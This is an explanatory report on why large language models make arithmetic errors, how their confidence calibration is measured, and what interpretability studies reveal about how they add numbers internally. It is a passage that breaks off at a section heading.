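# Arithmetic, self-knowledge and calibrated confidence in large language models: where they fail and what the failures show about reasoning

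## What is being tested and how it is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program built from many layers of simple connected units, that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Their record in mathematics is uneven. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) lists even harder feats, including solutions to some open conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős and a proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Yet it also calls LLMs "notoriously unreliable at arithmetic". *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading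 models of 2025 on adding pairs of numbers, and every model without a calculator made far more mistakes on long numbers than on short ones. This is puzzling because people learn arithmetic long before research mathematics. The contrast may be smaller now, as *Close enough?* notes that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often pass large calculations to a tool.

### How a model produces an answer

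A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units that a language model reads and writes. Different models' tokenizers split numbers differently. Qwen models use one token per digit, while Llama 3 fits up to three digits into a token. Bie and colleagues explain that GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, whereas a person would write 1,234,567.

The tokens then go through a forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to next token. Each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The number of layers is fixed, so the number of successive steps available for computing each token is fixed too. None of the intermediate results appear in the text.

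The software writes an answer one token at a time, appending each token to the text and running the network again, so it generates text from left to right. Schoolbook addition works from right to left because carries move that way, and *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) attributes the difficulty of long sums to this mismatch. For example, 4999 + 5000 = 9999, but 4999 + 5001 = 10000. Changing the last digit of the second number changes the first digit of the answer, which the model has to write before the others.

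A model can get around this by writing a series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token of working brings another forward pass, and later passes can read any carry already written down. The model can therefore start from the last column, as a pupil would, and copy out the result at the end.

How readily a model works like this depends on its training. Pre-training on raw text produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on chosen examples, then rewarding some outputs and penalising others based on human ratings or, in maths and code, on whether the answer passes a check. Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before it answers. Some let the user set how much of this reasoning the model does.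 *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) ran its number tests on Gemini 3 at both the minimal and high settings to isolate the effect of the extra hidden steps.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request, such as a few lines of Python, and software outside the network runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads. The score then measures the whole system. It depends on whether the model called the tool and whether it copied the result correctly, and Bie and colleagues saw a Gemini model with code execution fail at both.

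An arithmetic score means little without the test conditions. For example, two studies used fair tests that measure different things. Bolton and colleagues allowed their small models at most ten new tokens per multiplication, too few for useful working. Bie and colleagues told their models to "Write just the answer", which discourages visible steps, but it is unclear how much a reasoning model wrote in its hidden chain of thought.

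### Three questions about one answer

Discussions of these failures often conflate whether a model can get the answer, whether it can say how it got the answer, and whether it can tell if the answer is right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses notation that helps separate these questions. It represents a response to a question $x$ as $(r, a, c)$, where $r$ is a reasoning trace, $a$ is an answer, and $c$ is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that $a$ is correct.

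Getting the answer concerns only $a$, which a tester compares with a key and marks right or wrong. Bolton and colleagues accept a product only if every digit is correct, so an answer with one wrong digit scores the same as a random wrong number. Testers must still decide which responses count as correct. Bie and colleagues ignore commas and accept any response that contains the true sum, so "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" passes if the sum is 1234. That rule favours the models, which makes the failures Bie and colleagues report harder to dismiss as a grading artefact.

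An account of how the model got its answer is a claim about what happened inside the network. The trace $r$ and any explanation the model gives afterwards are text generated by the same process as the answer, even though they look like such accounts. To check them, a researcher needs separate evidence of what the network computed, which an answer key doesn't provide.

Comparing $c$ with $a$ over many questions shows whether the model can tell if it is right. The model writes $c$ last, with the question, the trace and the answer in its context. The confidence figure is therefore also a prediction, and it can be wrong even when the answer is right.

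A model can easily have one of these abilities without the others. A quiz contestant who gets half the questions wrong, but marks exactly those answers as guesses, judges their own answers perfectly despite a mediocre score. A bookkeeper who adds using a personal shortcut may still describe the school method when asked. Self-knowledge here means what a model can correctly report about itself, either how it computed an answer or which questions it can answer. Success at one kind of report is not evidence of success at the other.

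### Where a confidence figure comes from

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe three kinds of confidence signal. Token probabilities exist whether or not anyone asks for them. The probability of a whole answer $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question $x$ and the tokens already written:

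$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is about 0.65. Longer answers tend to get lower products because they have more factors, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, which here gives about 0.87. The choice of formula alone raises the confidence by more than 0.2.

Stated confidence is the probability the model gives, in words or figures, that its answer is right, as in "I am 80% sure". Behaviour is a looser signal of confidence. A model may hedge or abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know").

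A model's token probabilities can match its accuracy well while its stated confidence does not, or the reverse, so a claim that a model is "well calibrated" should specify which signal was measured. Chatbot users see only the text, so they have to rely on the stated confidence and any hedging. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-training tends to harm calibration even where it raises accuracy.

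### Calibration, overconfidence and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it agrees with accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. No single answer can show this. Researchers collect many answers, sort them by confidence into bins, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its size:

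$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $\mathrm{acc}$ and $\mathrm{conf}$ are the accuracy and the mean confidence within it. Zero is perfect. Because the formula takes absolute values, it hides the direction of the error, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, therefore report overconfidence separately:

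$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Across their question sets the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, an overconfidence of 9 points.

Take a model that answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 22 | 18 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
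| All | 100 | 70 | 30 | 0.70 | |

Mean confidence is $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.78$, so overconfidence is $0.78 - 0.70 = 0.08$. ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. The two figures are equal because the model is too confident in both bins.

They can differ, and ECE also depends on where the bins fall. Suppose 28 of the 40 less confident answers had been right instead of 22. That bin would then be underconfident by 0.10 while the other stayed overconfident by 0.10, and ECE would be 0.10. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the errors nearly cancel. Accuracy is 0.76, mean confidence is 0.78, and ECE falls to 0.02. Researchers have no common rule for choosing bins, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little. Michael and colleagues use ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0, while *Know When You're Wrong* (2026)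 uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers.

An ECE of 0.08 looks respectable. A user of this model would still have trouble knowing which answers to check, because 12 of its 30 mistakes carry the higher confidence and 22 of its 70 right answers carry the lower one. Discrimination is the name for what is missing here, the power of confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one right and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

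$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The example has $70 \times 30 = 2100$ pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in $48 \times 18 = 864$ of them, and the two tie in $48 \times 12 + 22 \times 18 = 972$. Ties count as half, so AUROC is $(864 + 486)/2100$, or about 0.64.

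Measuring the area under the ROC curve gives the same number. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) records two rates at each confidence threshold: the share of right answers at or above it (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong answers at or above it (the false positive rate). In the example, a threshold of 0.9 gives 48/70 and 12/30, or about 0.69 and 0.40. The area under straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.40, 0.69) to (1, 1) is 0.64.

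A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, imagine a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for picking out errors. *Know When You're Wrong* reports the reverse in open models whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

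The Brier score, another common measure, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both properties. The model in the example, with its two levels of confidence, scores 0.202, which is only slightly better than the 0.210 it would score with a confidence of 0.7 on every answer.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more weight. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as less useful in deployment because it doesn't measure whether stated confidence matches accuracy. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first, and they have the better case when the aim is to catch errors. Relabelling the example's 0.9 as 0.8 and its 0.6 as 0.55 reduces ECE to zero but leaves AUROC at 0.64. Anyone with enough graded answers can correct calibration this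 way, but no relabelling that keeps the order of the answers will improve the ranking. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and AUROC depends only on the order. But someone deciding how much to stake on an answer marked "80%" needs the number itself to be right.

Developers publish little about calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe their check as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

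### Two readings of the failures

General reasoning means applying a method correctly to cases unlike those in the training material, including longer ones. Long sums seem well suited to testing this, because the method for adding two-digit numbers also works for 200-digit numbers.

On one reading, the failures show that the model has no general method, only many partial rules that work on familiar cases and fail on other sums. Bie and colleagues similarly conclude that current models are "not finding reliable implementations for addition" and use error-prone strategies instead.

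The other reading is that the model has a general method but makes mistakes in executing it. If each step independently fails with a small probability $p$, a calculation with $n$ steps is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. With a 1% error rate per step, a 50-step calculation has about a 61% chance of being correct, even though the method is sound. *AI-rithmetic* also offers evidence for this reading, finding that carrying errors look largely like independent random failures.

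Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, make a related distinction between tasks on which a model plainly fails and tasks on which it seems competent until small changes disrupt its performance. This distinction concerns behaviour, and they leave open whether the underlying procedure resembles human reasoning. The same interpretation need not fit every task. A model could add by a general method that it executes badly, and multiply by a collection of partial rules.

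## Where models go wrong when they add long numbers

The fullest record of addition mistakes is *AI-rithmetic*, by Bie and five colleagues at Google. They tested seven systems on 10,000 problems, using 100 pairs of random, equally long numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits. The systems were GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, the smaller Gemma 3 27B, and three versions of Gemini 2.5 (Flash, Pro, and Pro with the ability to run code). The prompt template was "What is A + B? Write just the answer." None of the other wordings they tried raised accuracy significantly.

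The grading was lenient about wording but not about digits: if the true sum was 1234, a response of 9991234000 failed.

Bie and colleagues plotted accuracy against length but gave no table of figures. Accuracy began to fall early, and most models were already making a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5's plot runs from 70% to 100%, so even at its worst length it apparently got about seven sums in ten right. Across all the models, at least 17,971 of the 70,000 answers, or more than a quarter, were wrong. That many contained a shifted number, a wrong carry of one particular kind, or both.

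Accuracy did not always fall as the sums got longer. Some of this variation is noise, because with 100 problems per length, a model that is right 80% of the time will often score 4 points higher or lower by chance. But GPT-5's accuracy rises and falls in a regular pattern, which chance would not produce.

### Did the models work the sums out first?

Bie and colleagues describe the models they tested as "frontier reasoning models" but give no reasoning setting for any of them, so it is unclear how much these scores show. GPT-5 may have written a long hidden chain of thought before each answer and still failed. But if it wrote little or none, the scores only measure how well the network adds while writing the answer from left to right.

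The reasoning setting can make a large difference to accuracy. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports results for Gemini 3 on 44 kinds of number task, including arithmetic, comparison and rounding. On inputs longer than the usual range, its accuracy was 63.4% with minimal reasoning and 85.0% with high reasoning. On inputs within the usual range, more reasoning lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4%. These figures pool many tasks and don't isolate the effect of reasoning on addition.

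The mistakes in *AI-rithmetic* look more like those of a system that did little step-by-step working. A pupil who adds from the right has already totalled a column before deciding whether to carry, so a 9 gives no reason to carry. Someone who writes from the left has to estimate whether a column will produce a carry before adding it up, and a small misjudgement changes the answer when the total is 9 or 10. Most of the models' carrying errors occurred at those totals. This evidence is only indirect, and running the same test with reasoning switched off and then on would be much better.

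### Shifted operands and close carries

Two errors account for most of the wrong answers. In a shifted-operand error, which Bie and colleagues call misalignment, the answer looks like the sum of the right numbers in the wrong columns. Here is a correct sum beside one in which the second number has slipped one place to the right:

```
   Correct          Shifted

   412305           412305
 + 263471         +  263471
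 --------         ---------
   675776           4386521
```

To find these errors, Bie and colleagues recalculated each sum with one number displaced by up to ten places in either direction. They counted an answer as shifted if its first six digits matched one of the displaced sums. They didn't require a longer match because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer, even when a shift has occurred. A random wrong answer would pass this check about 0.002% of the time, so coincidence can explain very few of the matches. They also excluded answers that repeated one of the two original numbers, since these often begin like a displaced sum.

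The other common error occurs at close carries, which are columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, including any carry from the right. In 324 + 135 = 459, the last column sums to 9, so a model that wrongly carries will begin the answer with 46 instead of 45. In 324 + 136 = 460, the last column sums to 10, so a model that fails to carry will begin the answer with 45 instead of 46.

Bie and colleagues read each answer from left to right and classified it by the first digit that differed from the true sum, so in the first example any answer from 460 to 469 counts as a close-carry error. An answer is far more likely to pass this check by accident than the one for shifts, but a wrong digit chosen at random would still qualify only about 2% of the time. The researchers also plotted every combination of first wrong digit and neighbouring column total, and the two combinations that define a close-carry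 error were far more common than any other.

| Model | Digits per token | Share of errors that are shifts or close carries | Most common shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 digit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 digits |
| GPT-4o | up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 digits |
| GPT-5 | up to 3 | 62.9% | not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 digit |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 digit |

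The percentages are shares of each model's mistakes, so they do not measure how many mistakes a model made. Gemini 2.5 Pro made far more shifted-operand errors than GPT-5. Judging by the plotted counts, its most common shift occurred roughly 2,000 times in 10,000 answers, while GPT-5's occurred fewer than about 100 times.

The most common error also differs between models. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close-carry errors, while most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were shifts. Carrying alone therefore doesn't explain why models get long sums wrong. Only 543 of the 17,971 answers showed signs of both errors.

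A close-carry error usually makes only a digit or two wrong, whereas a shift makes nearly the whole answer wrong. For sums of 40 to 80 digits, Bie and colleagues counted how many single-digit edits would turn each wrong answer into the right one. Most models' wrong answers fell into two clusters. One cluster needed few edits and included many close-carry errors, while the other needed many edits and was mostly shifts.

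Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits long. Others fit none of these descriptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, about 40% or more of the errors had causes other than shifts and close carries.

### How the grouping of digits matters

The most common shift is three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which have tokens of up to three digits, and one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models, which have single-digit tokens. These models therefore tend to slip by one whole token. (Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes for Claude and Gemini from the token counts that the companies' own software returns for numbers of different lengths.) In every model except GPT-5, nearly all the shifts move the second number to the right, as if the first number were longer. The researchers suggest that this may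 come from the common practice of writing the longer number first.

GPT-5's accuracy gives clearer evidence that tokens matter. Its tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so a 12-digit number becomes four full tokens, and a 13-digit number becomes four full tokens plus one with a single digit. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which makes every token full. Bie and colleagues found this by grouping the lengths by their remainder after division by three. Each group contains at least 3,300 sums, so the noise at individual lengths largely averages out.

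Both numbers in a problem had the same length, so their tokens lined up with each other. Only the short token changed from one length to the next. It plausibly causes trouble because it changes the value of every token before it. In 123456789, the token 456 stands for thousands, as it would if the number were written with commas. The same token stands for tens in 1234567 and hundreds in 12345678.

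Bie and colleagues then looked for this pattern in the other models. They took the Fourier transform of each model's rate of shifted-operand errors to detect anything that repeats at regular intervals. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all showed a strong pattern that repeats every three digits, but the models with single-digit tokens did not.

Giving each digit its own token would not necessarily solve the problem. The models with single-digit tokens tended to make more shifted-operand errors overall. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may help prevent shifts, and that mixing token lengths cancels some of the benefit. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differ in much more than their tokenizers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of tokenization.

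An earlier study, *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), avoided that difficulty by changing the grouping within the same model. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using separators to group digits from the right, so that 1234567, for example, would reach the model as 1, 234 and 567. Accuracy was up to 20% higher than with the default grouping from the left. Since the model and the sums were the same, the grouping must have caused the difference.

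Singh and Strouse traced most of the gap in GPT-3.5 to one highly regular error pattern, which they thought might reflect a systematic but flawed way of reasoning. When they asked a model to repeat the numbers with their digits grouped from the right before answering, it regained the lost accuracy, so the default grouping had not destroyed any information it needed. Larger models overcame more of the effect but not all of it. GPT-5's better results at every third length suggest that some of it remained in 2025.

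### Are the carrying errors independent?

Shifts depend on how a number breaks into tokens. Close-carry errors look more like isolated slips, and the formula $(1-p)^n$ offers a way to test this. Bie and colleagues, who credit the formula to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, let $n$ be the number of close carries in a sum and $p$ the chance of failing at each one. They assume the model gets all the other columns right.

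About a fifth of columns are close carries, meaning they total 9 or 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 9 sum to 8, 10 sum to 9, and 9 sum to 10. In a long sum, a column receives a carry of 1 about half the time. A total of 9 therefore occurs in about 9.5% of columns (half of the 10% whose digits sum to 9, plus half of the 9% whose digits sum to 8). By the same calculation, a total of 10 occurs in another 9.5%.

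So a 50-digit sum has about 10 close carries. If a model gets 2% of close carries wrong, its chance of getting the whole sum right is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. The table gives this chance for other lengths and failure rates.

| Failure rate per close carry | 20 digits (about 4 close carries) | 50 digits (about 10) | 100 digits (about 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
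| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |

A model can therefore get 98% of close carries right and still get a third of 100-digit sums wrong. Reliable long addition needs an extremely low failure rate at each step, which is hard for a system that, unlike a calculator, is only usually right.

To see whether real mistakes behave this way, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long. They kept only the answers that were either right or contained a close-carry error, and chose $p$ for each model to match its error rate on these sums. Because they fitted $p$ in this way, the formula was bound to give the right overall error rate. The real test is where the first mistake falls. If the errors are independent, the chance that it comes after exactly $i$ correct close carries is

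$$p(1-p)^i$$

If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each close carry, the chance that it makes its first mistake at a particular one falls from 2% for the first close carry to about 1.5% for the fifteenth. A model that lost track as it went along would make its first mistake at the later ones more often than this.

The observed positions are often close to the predicted ones, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several other models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, which Bie and colleagues link to a general improvement on the lowest digits. That would make sense for a system that writes from the left, because few columns that could send a carry remain near the end of a number. GPT-5 made only a few close-carry errors at any position on these sums, so its results provide little evidence either way.

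The formula fits well, but the researchers tested it at only one value of $n$, so it's unclear whether accuracy falls with length at the predicted rate. The formula also leaves out shifts, the main error of both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. And it predicts a steady decline as sums get longer, so it can't explain GPT-5's better results at every third length.

Newer figures allow a rough check on the rate of decline. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 100 random sums at each length. They disabled its hidden reasoning and, in one version of the test, asked for the sum alone. In that version, it got 26% right at 35 digits and 13% at 50. These results are close to the 24% and 13% that a constant, independent 4% chance of error in each column would produce. However, two lengths are limited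 evidence, and Barman and colleagues did not sort these mistakes by type.

Independent slips can't explain the result of another of their experiments. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned six models, from the 2019 model GPT-2 up to one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on 50,000 examples of arithmetic with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested addition on numbers up to four digits longer. Accuracy was close to perfect within the training lengths and collapsed just beyond them. With a failure rate of 2% per close carry, an extra digit should lower accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The collapse looks much more like the lack of a general method than random errors in applying one. However, these were mostly very small models with narrow training, and the commercial models in *AI-rithmetic* have no known boundary of this kind.

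### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have published a repeat of the 100-digit test on the leading models of late 2026. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports exact-match scores of 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 on its longer inputs, though both models got more than 60% of the individual digits right. Those scores again mix addition with harder tasks, such as work on fractions and scientific notation, so they don't show how often either model gets a long sum wrong. On multiplication, the informal web page *LLM Mental Math* reported perfect scores in June 2026 for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 on seven products, the largest with nine-digit factors. It would be surprising if models that can do this still failed often at 20-digit addition, but seven products are too few to show much about sums of 100 digits.

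The evidence is better for small open models, which still have serious trouble. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two, four and six digits. After its last stage of training, the model often failed to finish six-digit sums because its output degenerated, so Dalton limited some of the analysis to four digits.

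Such networks can hold an exact method for addition, so their errors do not seem to come from an inherent inability to add. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters). In all ten official runs, the altered model got every sum right at every length in the final test, including lengths above 12 digits, which the agent had not been able to try. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the larger model on the same practice material, its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, so ordinary training did not find an exact method.

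## How a model adds two numbers without writing any steps

The altered Qwen networks gave exact sums because an agent had written the procedure for addition into their weights. In ordinary training, developers neither supply a procedure nor choose what the network learns to do instead. To find out what it has learned, researchers record the network's internal activity while it does a short sum, then alter that activity.

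The models in these studies are transformers, the standard design for LLMs. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token using thousands of neurons, simple units that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. In the experiments on short sums, each number usually fits into one token, so the network has to produce the whole answer in a single forward pass, at the equals sign.

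A neuron's activity may vary with some property of the numbers without affecting the answer. Researchers usually test for an effect with activation patching. They run the model on two different sums, copy one component's activity from the first run into the second, and see whether the answer changes. In an ablation, they switch a component off or hold its activity at its average level.

### Many partial rules

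Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, applied these tests to four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, which they describe in most detail, attention does little of the calculating. Three attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign, where MLPs in the second half of the network work out the answer. For addition, six heads and the MLPs preserved 97% of the model's performance when the researchers held everything else at its average level. The 97% is based on the score the model gave the right answer, on sums it already gets right, so it is not a measure of accuracy.

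Within those later MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough, and most of them respond to simple patterns. Some respond when a number or the result falls in a certain range, and others when it has certain digits or leaves a certain remainder after division. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron responds because the result is in the range from 150 to 180, and it raises the scores of all 31 answers in that range. Other neurons raise the scores of answers with the right remainder or digits, and 158 ends up with the highest total score.

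Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule, though the standard was fairly loose. They chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons first, and a match required only 60% overlap between the problems that fit the rule and those that most activated the neuron.

The ablations are stronger evidence. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%. The model often still answered correctly because several rules support each answer. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, drawn from all the rules that applied to a problem, brought Pythia-6.9B's accuracy close to zero. Switching off the same number of important neurons, chosen at random, lowered accuracy much less.

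The rules also partly explain wrong answers. In a comparison of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama 3 8B, the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The failures therefore seem to come from weak or misfiring rules rather than missing ones.

A collection of partial rules can be a good method. If the rules reliably covered every possible final digit and every range of sizes, they would get every sum within those ranges right.

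### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a process much closer to a single method. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

They found that the models store a number partly as a size and partly as a set of waves, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Each wave works like a dial. On the dial with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 all point the same way, so the dial records the last digit. In mathematical terms, nine quantities describe a number $a$:

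$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape a generalised helix, because a point that goes round a circle while moving steadily along a line traces a helix. To add two numbers, the model turns each dial by the second number's amount, starting from the first number's position. Here is the calculation for 36 + 59, with the positions written as remainders:

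| Period of the dial | 36 | 59 | Sum | What the sum's position means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | ends in 0 or 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | close to 95, or to 195 |

On the dial with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. The number 36 points to 216 degrees and the number 59 to 324 degrees. These angles add up to 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, so the dial ends at 180 degrees, which is 5, without a separate carrying step.

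The dial with period 100 alone would give the last two digits if the model could read it perfectly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are farther apart on the dials with shorter periods, which makes the last digit more reliable. All four dials read the same for 95 and 195, so the model uses size to distinguish them.

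Representing numbers by size alone works badly for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers, and the fit was almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.997$). But adding positions along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, while GPT-J itself scored more than 80%.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the codes for the two numbers to the equals sign. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the code for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test this, the researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the code for the right one. Patching in a version rebuilt from the nine quantities raised the right answer's score 86% as much as patching in the real activity. For a version rebuilt from a polynomial with the same number of terms, the figure was 37%. About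 1% of the neurons were enough to complete 80% of the sums, and replacing their inputs with values calculated from the waves kept roughly three quarters of that performance.

One important step is missing. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the MLPs combine two codes into one. They suspect that the model uses identities such as

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

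but they didn't find this calculation in the network. The code for the sum also explained less of the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models, which probably uses other methods as well.

GPT-J's mistakes fit the idea of dials well. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. The more likely cause is that the scores for possible answers peak at every tenth number, so 85 and 105 also score highly when the correct answer is 95. A forgotten carry could also make an answer 10 too low, but sums that needed a carry were not significantly more common among those mistakes than among the others.

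### Following 36 + 59 through Claude

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this same sum in 2025. They replaced parts of the network with more interpretable units and mapped how those units influence one another on a single prompt. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) summarise the result as two separate paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

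To add 36 and 59, one path in the model combines their approximate sizes to get a rough total, while the other combines 6 and 9 to get a last digit of 5. Suppose the rough total is between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. Any range of ten consecutive numbers that contains the true sum would work.

The size estimate therefore replaces the carry, and it can be off by several units without causing a mistake. If it is off by too much, the answer will usually be wrong by exactly 10, which is GPT-J's most common error. When asked how it adds, Claude describes a quite different method, carrying the 1 as taught in school.

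A trace covers only one sum, so this one doesn't show how often Claude adds this way. But other models split the work similarly. Zhou and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Bolton and colleagues, studied GPT-J, Phi-2 and a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic. They found that MLPs use slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while attention layers use fast waves to compute remainders.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

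Experiments by Baeumel and colleagues suggest that models handle the ones, tens and hundreds separately. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three-digit addition and subtraction. The Llama and OLMo models read and write a number like 347 as one token, so tokenization doesn't force them to treat its digits separately.

The researchers scored each neuron by how well its activity separated problems with different digits in a given column. For instance, a neuron that responds similarly to 157 + 431 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units circuit, because both sums have 7 + 1 in the last column. They then patched one circuit at a time. Take 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773. Copying only the units neurons' activity from the second sum into the first should change just the last digit, giving 573.

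Llama 3 8B gave the predicted answer in 51% of additions when the researchers patched the units circuit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the 70B model were only 15% to 33.5%. These are fairly strong results, since a random disturbance would rarely change exactly one digit to exactly the predicted value. But the circuits aren't cleanly separated, because patching the units in Llama 3 8B also made it about 11 percentage points more likely that both the units and the tens would change. The researchers reported the best of seven cut-offs for each circuit, which probably inflates the rates.

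These problems contained no carries, because a carry makes one column depend on another. Baeumel and colleagues report that sums with carries use the same mechanisms. But fully independent circuits couldn't add 36 and 59, so information about the carry must pass between the columns.

### When the first digit depends on the last

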